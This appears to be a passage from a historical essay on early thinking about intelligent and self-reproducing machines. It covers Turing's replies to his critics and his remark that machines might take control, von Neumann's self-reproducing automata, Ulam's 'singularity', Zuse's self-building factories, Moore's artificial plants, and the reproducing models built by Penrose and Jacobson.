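A more technical objection came from mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had proved a related result about machines, and the argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a machine M takes descriptions of other machines and predicts whether each will ever output "yes". A second machine, D, waits for M's prediction about D and outputs "yes" only if M predicts that it never will. Any prediction M makes about D is therefore wrong, so M can avoid a mistake only by making no prediction about D. In that case D waits forever and never outputs "yes". A person who follows the argument can see that D never will, even though M cannot predict it.

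Critics concluded that human mathematicians have a power that no machine can have. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect was free of the limits that apply to machines. He added that people also get many questions wrong, and that someone who catches one machine in an error has beaten only that machine. Some person might be cleverer than a given machine, he wrote, but another machine might be cleverer than that person.

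The theorem also concerns machines that never give a wrong answer. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He asked for "fair play" for machines, because mathematicians are forgiven the blunders they make when trying out new techniques. In "A Heretical Theory" he went further, arguing that sometimes finding an entirely new method unavoidably makes a mathematician liable to error. His only evidence was what he called a well-known fact, that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods.

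Copeland suggests that, for Turing, learning ultimately defeated the objection, since a machine that learns becomes a series of different machines, each able to prove more than the last. Learning alone would not be enough, because a machine and its fixed procedure for learning are together still a single machine, and the theorem applies to that machine too if it gets no outside help and never makes a mistake. Turing's answer therefore also relied on the machine being able to make mistakes.

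Turing's proposed machine would produce some false statements, and he wanted people to judge it by how often it was right. A machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every truth, but it would print about as many falsehoods and so would be worthless as a guide. He also noted that a machine could reliably check a formal proof in the system of *Principia Mathematica*, the early twentieth-century attempt to derive mathematics from logic. These points suggest an arrangement he did not spell out, in which an unreliable machine produces candidate proofs and a reliable one checks them. This would work for new proofs within the accepted rules, but it would not help in deciding whether to accept a new rule.

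The 1950 paper makes invention seem to require less risk of error. The rules of logic allow very many moves at each step of a proof, and Turing wrote that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". A bad choice wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. A machine could also learn some principles for choosing by itself, such as avoiding a method once another has proved quicker. If he was right, a machine could find ingenious new proofs without asserting anything false, and would have to risk error only when it went beyond its rules.

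### Jefferson's sonnet

In a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Two days later The Times quoted Turing, who by then also worked at Manchester. In the part of the quotation reproduced by Information Age, a technology site, he looked forward to machines working in fields normally reserved for the human intellect and eventually competing there on equal terms.

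Turing replied at more length in 1950. He argued that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People normally avoid this conclusion by the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners ask questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. Turing imagined a machine that had written Shakespeare's line about a summer's day and could explain why "a winter's day" would not do, even though Christmas is a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance".

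Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought people could decide how a machine would do in the imitation game without solving the mystery. The claim that machines could outdo people at invention can likewise be judged without solving it. Even if Jefferson was right that no machine could take pleasure in its successes, a machine might still have more successes than a person.

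### "Our feeble powers"

At the end of "A Heretical Theory", Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

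The published versions of this passage differ slightly. Turing's mother printed the talk, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of him. Copeland worked from a typist's copy and includes a clause that somebody had added by hand from Turing's own typescript. In that clause, Turing gives the intellectuals another job, "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The prediction about speed does not depend on the added clause.

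Readers disagree about how seriously to take the passage. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads it as satire with a serious purpose. In his view, Turing was attacking intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power, and hoped machines would make their work ordinary and mechanical. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, and the joke about masters and gibberish fits it well. He also thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible.

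Copeland calls the vision "comic-strip stuff", though he thinks it reveals how well Turing understood the potential of computers when the only existing ones were tiny. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, wrote of radical qualities muted by an English sense of humour. Gonçalves objects that views broadcast by the BBC were hardly muted. He also rejects the picture of Turing as an irresponsible scientist like Dr Frankenstein. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, described *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as "propaganda", meant to make people take intelligent computers seriously. Gonçalves is more convincing about tone, since the joke about the intellectuals makes a point Turing had made before, but a serious purpose is not evidence that the prediction was correct.

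In the talk, Turing gave two reasons to expect rapid progress: the machines would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". Both would help machines keep what they learned. But people also talk to one another and leave books behind when they die, so the machines' advantage is one of degree, and Turing did not try to measure it. He did not mention what may be a stronger reason, that an educated machine, unlike a human pupil, could be saved and copied. His engineer could return the machine to an earlier state when something went wrong, which suggests that this would be possible.

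Turing's other writings didn't argue that machines would surpass people quickly either. In his 1950 paper, he noted that computer parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this only as a "margin of safety" against losses of speed elsewhere. He expected a child machine's education to take about as much work as a human child's. His phrase "it would not take long" applied only after machine thinking had begun, and he was cautious about when that would be. In his other radio talk of 1951, he said that if machines did come to surpass people, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. In 1952 he thought that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred.

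Turing described parts of a loop in which machines design better machines, but not the whole loop. In the passage about feeble powers, machines improve by living on and talking, and none of them designs a better one. In 1947 he described the computer taking over the masters' job of programming. In 1950 he described it predicting the effects of changes to its own structure, while a human experimenter designed better and better child machines. The loop would be complete if the computer also took over the experimenter's job. Turing did not write down that step in these texts, but his wartime colleague I. J. Good later made it the centre of his own argument.

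Turing's argument also relied less on machines building better machines than Butler's or Campbell's did. He explained in "Can Digital Computers Think?" that because a digital computer is universal, imitating a more complicated brain takes a longer program and more storage but not a more complicated computer. He thought imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. He had suggested in 1947 that computers would eventually look after their own repairs, but he left building larger ones to engineers.

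## John von Neumann on self-reproducing machines, 1948–1953

John von Neumann asked whether a machine could do the building that Turing left to engineers, and whether it could build a machine more complicated than itself. He discussed these questions at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain in Pasadena in September 1948, and in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He then worked on them in a long manuscript in 1952–53, which he never finished.

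There is a good argument that no machine could reproduce itself. Von Neumann wrote in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the published version of the Hixon lecture, that if machine A can build machine B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B. A must also contain the equipment to read that description and act on it. A should therefore be more complicated than B, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. If each machine in a line built the next, the machines would then get simpler with every generation.

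Living things break this rule, because their offspring are as complicated as they are, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the posthumous book that contains the Illinois lectures and the manuscript, von Neumann (1966) remarked that anyone could come to find either conclusion obvious within a minute, although the two contradict each other. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarized this work in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958), which quotes von Neumann as not wanting to hear either that everybody knows machines can reproduce themselves or that everybody knows they can't.

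Von Neumann used "complication" mainly to mean how difficult a machine's tasks were, rather than how intricate the machine was. He admitted that the idea was vague, and he thought it would need worked examples. Physicists had likewise studied simple mechanical systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

### The parts

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of parts, catching the ones it needed and joining them together. He wanted parts of intermediate complexity, because there would be no problem left to solve if each part could do as much as a whole organism, and the problem would become one of physics if the parts were single atoms.

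Arthur Burks, who edited the book, reconstructed a list of eight parts from notes and memories of talks von Neumann gave in June 1948. Four of them handle signals. One passes on a signal from any of its inputs, another needs two signals at once, a third passes on a signal unless a second signal blocks it, and the fourth generates signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that shrinks to zero length when a signal reaches it, an organ that welds parts together, and an organ that cuts them apart.

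Von Neumann put off the question of fuel, and said that by simply assuming the parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His result would cover how to organize parts, but not how to make them.

### A constructor, a copier and a controller

The solution uses three machines and a description:

- **A, the universal constructor,** builds any machine whose description it is given. The description is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.
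- **B, the copier,** copies any such chain without interpreting it.
- **C, the controller,** switches A and B on in the right order and separates the finished product from its parent.

Von Neumann modelled A on Turing's universal machine of 1936, which can imitate even a much larger machine when given that machine's description. A can likewise build machines larger than itself. The extra complexity comes from the description, which grows with the machine it describes, while A stays the same.

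Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. Reproduction starts from A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, and goes as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns the one description into two.
2. C starts A, which reads one of the two as instructions and builds a new A + B + C. A uses up that description as it goes.
3. C ties the other description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine has everything the old machine started with. The old machine has no description left and can't reproduce again, but Burks points out that if B makes three descriptions instead of two, the old machine can keep one.

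The machine has to use the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, because no description could cover itself. In the manuscript of 1952–53, a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* squares needs a description at least 2n + 12 squares long, so a machine of 100 squares needs at least 212. If the description also had to cover those 212 squares, it would describe 312 squares and be at least 636 squares long. Covering the added squares would make it longer again, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description therefore covers only A + B + C, and the child gets a description because B copies the parent's.

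He also had to show that the argument was not circular, since C seems to depend on a description of C. Von Neumann answered that, before choosing a particular machine X, he had defined A, B and C to work for any X. He was then free to choose A + B + C as X.

Von Neumann gave two reasons for having a machine build a duplicate from a description instead of by examining the original directly. In 1949 he said that a machine examining another would have trouble keeping track of what it had already examined, because parts connect in all directions. In the manuscript he gave a deeper reason, which is that inspecting a working machine could change it, while a description stays the same as the copier reads it. To find out what a part does, the copier has to stimulate it, and that could set off other parts.

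In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and B's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He added that the comparison fails in one respect, because a natural gene probably contains only general cues and not a complete plan.

### One more device

So far the child is only as complicated as its parent. Now let D be any other machine, such as a calculator, and give A + B + C a description that includes it:

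In von Neumann's scheme, A builds a machine from its description, B copies descriptions, C controls A and B, and D is any other machine. If φ(X) is the description of X, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). That is, A + B + C, given a description of itself combined with D, builds that combined machine and supplies it with a copy of the description.

If A + B + C has a million parts and the calculator has 10,000, the child has exactly 10,000 more parts than its parent, because their descriptions are the same length. The child can also do sums, which its parent cannot. This refutes the rule that a machine can build only simpler machines. The premise behind the rule still holds, because the parent carries a complete description of its child. But the parent can carry the description of a calculator without being able to calculate.

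The gain stops there because the child's description is the same as its parent's, so the grandchild will have the same calculator and nothing more. Each further gain needs a new description, which somebody or something has to write. In the discussion after the Hixon lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch told von Neumann that he envied him because his machines came with a blueprint, while psychiatrists had to work out an enemy's machine without one. Von Neumann's theory shows what a machine can do with a blueprint but does not explain how anyone gets a better one.

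Chance is one source of new descriptions. Von Neumann considered what would happen if a random change hit a single element of the machine or its description:

- A change in A, B or C itself usually stops the machine from reproducing properly.
- A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C gives a child that is probably sterile.
- A change in the part that covers D gives a child with a different device, D′. The child reproduces normally and passes D′ on to all its descendants.

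The child would not inherit a change to the parent's own calculator, because constructor A builds the child's calculator from the description. Von Neumann insisted on heritable mutations because otherwise a growing crystal would count as self-reproducing.

These mutations supply the variation for a selection loop but not the selection, and nothing in the scheme makes D′ more likely to be better than D. Von Neumann noted in the manuscript that machines reproducing in the same space would come into conflict, and that natural selection might then operate among them. He thought the conditions for this could be complicated and left them for later study.

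### "Explosive" synthesis

In the fifth Illinois lecture, von Neumann said that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that machines below that size can build only simpler ones. Above that size, he said, the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He had no good estimate of the critical size, but expected it to be in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

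The exact wording is uncertain, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the word "explosive". The recording of the lectures is lost, and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages. Burks kept von Neumann's phrases where he could and edited the rest heavily. In the Hixon lecture, whose publication he oversaw in 1951, von Neumann made the same point more mildly, writing that complication "beyond that level can become self-supporting and even increasing".

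Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this passage very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The threshold and the phrase "higher potentialities" give his reading some support. The phrase fits von Neumann's definition of complication as the ability to do difficult things, which is closer to intelligence than a count of parts would be.

But von Neumann's argument for the threshold doesn't support that much. He thought his conclusion held even if complication was measured by the number of parts, and by that measure D could be a heap of girders. A controller that added one girder to the description at every copying would make each generation more complicated than the last but no better at anything. Von Neumann also said nothing about speed, so by his definition a line of machines that took a thousand years to make each small gain would still be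 explosive.

More importantly, none of his machines designs anything. A and its descendants build whatever the description specifies, no matter how many devices the descendants have gained. For an intelligence explosion, D would have to be a machine that could design a better D and write out its description. A + B + C could then build the new D without being improved, because a universal constructor can already build any machine that the available parts allow. Von Neumann therefore solved the manufacturing problem in theory, but he did not discuss how a machine could design a more intelligent successor.

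The context also suggests that he was explaining evolution. His puzzle came from the history of life, and he called the appearance of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude" that only their self-reproduction could mitigate. Shannon read him this way in 1958, writing that machines above the critical size might be capable of self-reproduction "or even evolution (given a suitable definition of efficiency)". The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, thought von Neumann had explained why evolution can continue indefinitely. Organisms can become more complex through changes to their genetic instructions, with no need to redesign the machinery that reads them.

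In the same chapter, Taylor and Dorin argue that von Neumann saw self-reproduction and evolution as a means of producing complex machines that could solve real problems. On the page they cite, von Neumann asks whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler to more complicated types and from less efficient to more efficient ones, but he doesn't express the view they attribute to him. He certainly wanted to understand how to organize very large computers, but that is different from expecting them to evolve.

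In the lecture just before the one on critical size, von Neumann calculated that for a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes to run for seven hours without an error, each tube could fail no more than about once in 10^13 operations. He said that real tubes were not that reliable. A machine with a million such parts would need them to be 200 times more reliable than that. He thought engineers might be close to building the most complicated machines they could without a deeper theory of information, though he warned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

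On balance, Muehlhauser is right about the resemblance, but the evolutionary reading fits the lectures better. Von Neumann showed that machines need not get simpler as they build one another, but he gave no reason to think they would get more intelligent.

### McCulloch's learning machines

McCulloch added learning to the scheme in a talk in New York in September 1952. McCulloch (1952), in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, imagined machines that would want to play chess and would work out the rules from opponents who quit whenever the machine made an illegal move. Near the end he described von Neumann's proposal and said that such a self-reproducing machine, since it was "inherently capable of learning", could make other machines better adapted to their environment.

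This is closer to a design loop than anything in the Hixon lecture, because a machine could use what it had learned when it made its successors. But McCulloch did not explain how a machine would do this. A universal computer can run a learning program, but somebody has to provide one. And if the machine builds its successor from an unchanged description, the successor inherits nothing the machine learned.

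A few weeks later, in October 1952, von Neumann sent a colleague the first chapter of his manuscript. In it he wrote that there was no difficulty in adding devices that would alter a machine's description in response to outside stimuli. A machine's experiences could then change what its descendants inherited. Von Neumann called this a step in the right direction but thought it needed much more analysis to become really relevant. He promised to return to the idea but never did.

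Even with this connection, a machine that makes better-adapted machines does not necessarily make better designers. A robot that had learned to avoid cliffs could pass that on to its descendants without making them any better at learning. McCulloch applied the idea to the past, suggesting that humans were the product of a line of robots "begotten of simpler robots, back to the primordial slime". He had heard from two scientists, David Wheeler and Henry Quastler, that specifying a self-reproducing machine would take about as much information as a full-sized protein molecule could carry. If so, the critical size might be small enough for nature to have reached it without a designer.

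### Two hundred thousand squares

A machine that catches floating girders is hard to analyse mathematically, because one must track how every part moves. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann use a grid instead. The resulting cellular model divides an unlimited plane into squares, each in one of 29 states. At every tick of a clock, a square's next state depends only on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. Some states carry signals, and some signals can turn an empty square into a working one or erase a working one. A machine is a pattern of squares, and it builds another machine by sending signals that set distant squares to the right states.

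Von Neumann set out to prove in this model that a machine could perform any logical operation, that one machine could construct another, that a single machine could construct any other, and that a machine could reproduce itself. He thought he could only partly answer a fifth question, about evolution from simpler to more complicated machines, because it needed a clearer definition of efficiency. He worked on the design from September 1952 until some time in 1953. Burks found some serious errors in the manuscript, but he corrected them all and completed the design for the 1966 book.

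Most people first learned of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine from a magazine. Von Neumann lectured on it at Princeton in March 1953, but he had already promised his manuscript to the University of Illinois Press, so the mathematician John Kemeny wrote an article based on the lectures and the manuscript's first two chapters. *Man Viewed as a Machine* (Kemeny, 1955) appeared in Scientific American, which introduced it with the question of whether man himself was only a machine. A year later, Edward Moore proposed his artificial living plants in the same magazine.

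According to *From Idea to Reality*, Kemeny estimated that the machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares. To simulate the birth of one offspring, a computer would need room for at least twice that many, and no computer of the time could do it. The first working version, by Umberto Pesavento, appeared in 1995 and simplified the design somewhat. By then others had been experimenting with simpler self-reproducing patterns for decades, starting with Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran his on the computer at von Neumann's institute in 1953.

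Kemeny's figure gives a rough idea of how little intelligence self-reproduction requires. Five binary digits can record which of 29 states a square is in, so the whole machine and its description would fit into about a million digits. Turing estimated in 1950 that a machine would need about a thousand times as much storage to play the imitation game well.

The model also limits how fast the machines can multiply. Von Neumann considered machines that would go on producing offspring, each in a new place so that the families would not collide. If every machine made one copy per period, their number would double every period. But a signal can cross only one square per tick, so after *t* ticks a colony can't have spread more than *t* squares from its starting point in any direction. The area available to it grows roughly with the square of the time, which is soon too slow for the doubling to continue.

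### Ulam's "singularity"

The phrase that most often links von Neumann to the modern debate comes from a conversation with Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people lived. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

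Ulam does not mention computers or self-improving machines here. In the previous sentence, he reports von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science because "the interests of humanity may change". He doesn't date the conversation or make clear who came up with the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft hastily to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he may not have remembered it exactly.

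Both men would have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity". The function 1/x² has an ordinary singularity at zero, because it grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from either side. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity there. It grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from above and shrinks to zero as *x* approaches from below, and if *x* is complex, it can come as close as one likes to any value. If they chose the term with care, they may have meant a point beyond which nobody could predict events, rather than one where progress becomes infinitely fast.

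They may not have been thinking of progress at all. Ulam also recalled that after the Second World War, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

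## Konrad Zuse on factories that grow and build computers, 1941–1957

Konrad Zuse asked how small a set of machines could reproduce itself if it also had to make its own parts, such as gears, and the machines that cut them. Von Neumann's hypothetical machine, by contrast, floated among finished parts and only had to assemble them into a copy of itself. In his 1957 lecture, Zuse connected his question with the prospect of computers that invent.

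### The workshop problem

Zuse trained as a civil engineer in Berlin and worked during the war as a stress analyst at the Henschel aircraft factory. He built his computers in his spare time with help from friends. The Z3, which was working by 1941, contained 2,400 telephone relays.

Zuse looked back on those years in a 1987 talk that appears in the IEEE Computer Society's *Konrad Zuse*. One of his wartime projects used computers in a factory. Henschel was developing remote-controlled bombs, and the metal wings and tailplanes came out slightly wrong, so a mechanic measured them at about 80 points and someone calculated the adjustments. Zuse built a relay computer that did this calculation for two years, two shifts a day. He then built another that read the gauges itself. It passed its trials on a production line, but the factory had to move before the machine went into full use.

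Zuse also realized that a computer could work on structures as well as numbers, and might therefore take on "construction design itself", which only the human mind had managed until then. A framework such as a roof truss, for example, is a set of joints with bars between some pairs of them, so its structure can be written as a list of pairs that a computer can process. He learned chess to try out a notation for problems of this kind. He remembered telling friends in 1938 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in fifty years, and one did so after 59.

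Zuse's idea of a self-reproducing workshop goes back to the autumn of 1941. In *Stenografische Tagebuchnotizen ohne Titel* ("Shorthand diary notes without title"), Zuse (1941) headed his entry for 24 October "Ringgefüge technischer Neuerungen", or "ring structure of technical innovations". He began the next day's entry by supposing a set of machine tools with a certain ability, and on 16 November he took up the "problem of the workshop". The notes also include an example of a machine tool controlled by a computer. They predate von Neumann's Hixon lecture by seven years, and Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, take them as confirmation that Zuse arrived at the idea independently. A "ring" of innovations might suggest inventions that help to produce one another, but the heading is weak evidence that Zuse was already thinking of machines that improve themselves.

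### A factory that grows from a seed

Zuse waited more than fifteen years to publish. He spoke about the future of automation when the Technical University of Berlin gave him an honorary doctorate on 28 May 1957. Factories had mostly automated the mass production of identical goods. Zuse wanted automation to cover both the development and the production of goods that differ from one another.

Zuse started from a workshop whose machines can together make every machine in it. Suppose it has a lathe, a drill, a milling machine and a furnace. The furnace casts the frames for all four, and the lathe turns the shafts, including the shaft of the next lathe. If none of them can wind the coils for an electric motor, the workshop can't reproduce. Adding a coil winder helps only if the five machines can also make another coil winder, which may need parts that none of them can make. Machines have to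 be added until the set can make all its own members, a property Taylor and Dorin call closure. They see a similarity to Butler's earlier idea of machines that reproduce as a group.

A workshop like this could copy itself and also make machines it did not contain. The Zuse Institute Berlin's *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems* describes Zuse's idea as a universal factory that takes in raw materials and energy and makes various products, including its own means of production. Zuse then asked how simple a workshop could be if a complete industrial plant was to "crystallize out" (*auskristallisieren*) from it. He called this simplest workshop the technical germ cell. It need not contain a steel press, for instance, if it can make the tools that make the press for the plant.

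Zuse compared the germ cell with the axioms of mathematics, the few statements from which all the theorems of a theory follow. He later explained that the two differ in that a germ cell contains the rules for its own development, while axioms need a mathematician to derive the theorems. He thought that a computer, or even a body of mathematics, might develop from a simple beginning as a germ cell does.

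The simplest germ cell could still be the size of a large building. Zuse proposed that it should make a slightly smaller copy of itself, that the copy should make a smaller one, and so on down to a microscopic workshop, "the smallest in space" as well as the simplest. He reserved the name *die echte Keimzelle*, the real germ cell, for this workshop. The same steps in reverse would lead from it back up to a plant of ordinary size. Future engineers might plant factories instead of building them, and supply materials and energy while they grew.

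The American writer Philip K. Dick had used a similar image in his story "Autofac", published in November 1955. In the story, a nearly ruined factory shoots out a torrent of metal seeds that grow into miniature factories (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

### Twenty halvings

The shrinking would take surprisingly few generations. If the first workshop is ten metres across and each copy is half as big as its parent, the size after *n* copies is

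10 m / 2ⁿ, which for n = 20 is about 9.5 micrometres,

or roughly the size of a living cell. If each copy is only a tenth smaller than its parent, the same journey takes a little over 130 generations. That is still no great number for a process that runs by itself.

Precision is a much harder problem. Suppose the ten-metre workshop makes parts accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. To work equally well, its half-size copy has to be accurate to half of that, and the permitted error halves again with each further copy. After sixteen halvings the workshop is 0.15 millimetres across, and the permitted error is about 0.15 nanometres, which is less than the width of an iron atom. No tool can trim a part by less than an atom, so the last few workshops can't be scale models of the first.

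Other problems arise well before that. Each halving of a part's dimensions cuts its weight to an eighth but its surface area only to a quarter, so effects that depend on surface area, such as sticking, become twice as important relative to weight. At some point, a bolt would stay stuck to a gripper even after the jaws opened.

Zuse conceded that different physical principles and manufacturing methods apply at different sizes, and he left this as a significant problem for future research. This is a large concession, because if the methods have to change as the workshops shrink, the germ cell can't repeat one set of instructions on a smaller scale. Somebody has to design a series of workshops, each able to make a smaller one of a different design. Scaling back up needs its own solutions too, because each workshop then has to build one with eight times its own volume.

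Taylor and Dorin point out that Zuse also said nothing about the information and control that all this would require. Something has to store the plans, decide which machine to make next and notice when a part has come out wrong. Zuse had built a computer that did a little of this for aircraft wings, so he may have thought it was easier than the physical manufacturing. Von Neumann had worked out the information and control but took the manufacturing for granted, so neither man had a complete design.

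### Computers that invent

In a short final step, the lecture added that a germ cell that could make so many kinds of machine could also make computing devices. Zuse thought that artificial intelligence might evolve this way until it could carry out "Erfindungen und mathematischen Entwicklungen besser … als der Mensch" (inventions and mathematical developments better than man). The word *Entwicklung* is slightly ambiguous. It ordinarily means development, but mathematicians also use it for the expansion of a formula into a series, which is closer to calculation than to discovery. *Erfindungen* has no such modest reading, so the claim is still bold.

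Zuse's lecture described machines that invent, but he did not say what they might do to the workshop that had made them. The germ cell is itself an invention, so machines that invent better than people could presumably invent a better one. The better germ cell would make better computers, and these would improve it again. That would be recursive self-improvement with a factory inside the loop. According to the Zuse Institute Berlin, Zuse did expect that people who had mastered this technology could influence production so that increasingly complex plants would arise, but plants can become more complex without a computer redesigning them.

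Zuse had most of the ideas needed for recursive self-improvement. During the war he had thought about computers that design structures, and in 1957 he wanted to automate development as well as production. He did not take the small further step of connecting these ideas with the germ cell.

Without that connection, only a production loop remains. Doubling the number of plants would double their output of computers, but making more copies of a computer that cannot invent would not bring it any closer to inventing. Zuse relied on evolution to supply the missing ability and did not explain how it would work. Selection among computers would be expensive because the factory would have to build a whole computer for each trial. In the 1950s, customers of Zuse's firm used its relay computers to calculate lenses and to work out how to redistribute farmland. He could show that computers were useful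 in industry and that machine tools make machine tools, but he had no example of a computer that had invented anything.

Zuse asked his audience to forgive him for letting "the imagination play farther than is usual at scientific conferences". Taylor and Dorin make some allowance for the speech's lack of technical detail, since a brief address at a degree ceremony has no room for it.

### Moore's artificial living plants

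Edward Moore had already asked the practical questions that Zuse did not address. Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants*, doubted that anyone would ever build von Neumann's machine, because its only use was as a demonstration. He wanted a self-reproducing machine that could pay for itself.

The first model was to live on a beach. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, chlorine and carbon from the sea, and silicon and perhaps iron from the sand, and turn them into wires, gears, pipes and relays. People could harvest the plant for its main material, such as magnesium. Later models might live in deserts, on the open ocean or in Antarctica.

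Moore thought von Neumann had solved the main problem of logic. The electrical and mechanical engineering was harder than anything in the automatic factories of the day, but he believed it could be done with enough time and money. He considered the chemistry the hardest part and thought it might need advances beyond existing technology, because the machine had to refine every material that went into it, including the lining of its own smelter. He recommended using as few materials as possible, even if that made the machine less efficient. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he estimated that the work would take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, and several decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if it did not.

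An ordinary automatic factory would be simpler. Moore's answer was that its output stays constant, while a population of artificial plants grows exponentially. His test for choosing between designs, the doubling time, allowed for plants lost to breakdowns and hurricanes. Six months or a year would be a great success. The rate to beat was compound interest, and at 5% a year money doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.05 ≈ 14.2 years.

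At 5% interest, an investment roughly doubles in fourteen years, while a single plant that doubles every year becomes 16,384 plants. After thirty years, Moore wrote, there would be more than a billion. The $70 million, invested at 5%, would have grown to about $300 million by then, so the billion plants could match it by earning less than 30 cents each.

The test also favours small machines. The energy needed to make a plant grows with its mass, and so roughly with the cube of its length, but the sunlight it catches grows only with the square. A plant twice as long therefore needs about twice as long to collect the energy for a copy. Moore mentioned that algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. Besides being easy to plant, Zuse's microscopic germ cell therefore has the advantage that small workshops could multiply faster than large ones, if anyone could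 make them work.

Exponential growth soon runs out of room, so Moore gave his plants wheels or a propeller to keep them from dying in one another's shade. He suggested that they might migrate like lemmings to a place for harvesting. He saw a need for international controls and for agreement on who could use which areas. Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, commented in 1972 that people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect the ocean's minerals because they would be quieter.

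Moore advised against letting the plants evolve because they might develop undesirable characteristics, and because biologists did not understand evolution well enough for engineers to build it into a machine. He called exact copying safer "at least at the beginning", so he did not rule out evolution later. But he saw that a machine able to improve could also get worse, and he was willing to give up improvement to keep control. Zuse's germ cell had to evolve before it could lead to machines that invent, so under Moore's precaution it would have produced only ordinary computers.

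"The Maker of Computing Machines", a story published in the same year as Zuse's lecture by George Price, who later became known for his work on evolutionary theory, shows what Moore may have had in mind. An inventor builds a series of ever more capable computers and then robots. He wants the robots to be kind and cooperative but cannot turn this into explicit goals, so he gives them simple goals, such as finding fuel and staying in repair, and lets them learn others from experience. They learn to torture and kill one another. They also learn to build computers, but only some of the inventor's earlier designs, which are simpler than the robots themselves, and the inventor still makes the better machines.

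### Blocks and toy trains

By 1959 two people had built physical objects that reproduced, but neither had tried to build a factory. One of them, Lionel Penrose, was curious about the first living things and made wooden blocks that linked up in pairs when he shook them. He wrote that year, in a passage preserved in Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959), that he and his son Roger had approached the problem "without the encumbrance of prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells". They wanted the simplest parts from which a self-reproducing machine could be made.

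Penrose's later models had extra hooks, guides and release mechanisms that let them copy chains of any length, imitating how DNA serves as a template for its own copying. He filmed some of them for a genetics congress in Montreal in 1958. The Montreal Gazette called the implications "tremendous—and a little terrifying" and worried about a replicator getting out of control. A cybernetics organization sold the simple blocks to schools.

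Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor at Brooklyn College, used a model railway. His "organism" was a pair of cars on a siding, an A car in front of a B car. The A car carried instructions on a device inspired by the punched card, and the B car could detect passing cars and switch the points. Loose A and B cars ran round the main track. When a suitable A car came by, the pair diverted it onto the next siding, then did the same with a B car, forming a second A-B pair beside the first.

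Jacobson had built all of the new pair's abilities into the loose cars beforehand. The first pair did not even copy its instructions, because every A car on the track already contained them. If Jacobson had put an improved A car in the first pair, its offspring would still have consisted of whatever ordinary cars came round next. He described a version that would copy the instructions from parent to child, but did not build it. He remarked that living beings are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts".

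Penrose's chains came closer to heredity. Their units could be arranged in different orders, and each copy kept the order of the original. But the order did not affect what the chain did, so a copying error changed only the order. Penrose argued that such structures might one day act on their surroundings, and that natural selection could then work on them. In von Neumann's terms, Penrose had built a copier of descriptions but no constructor to carry them out.

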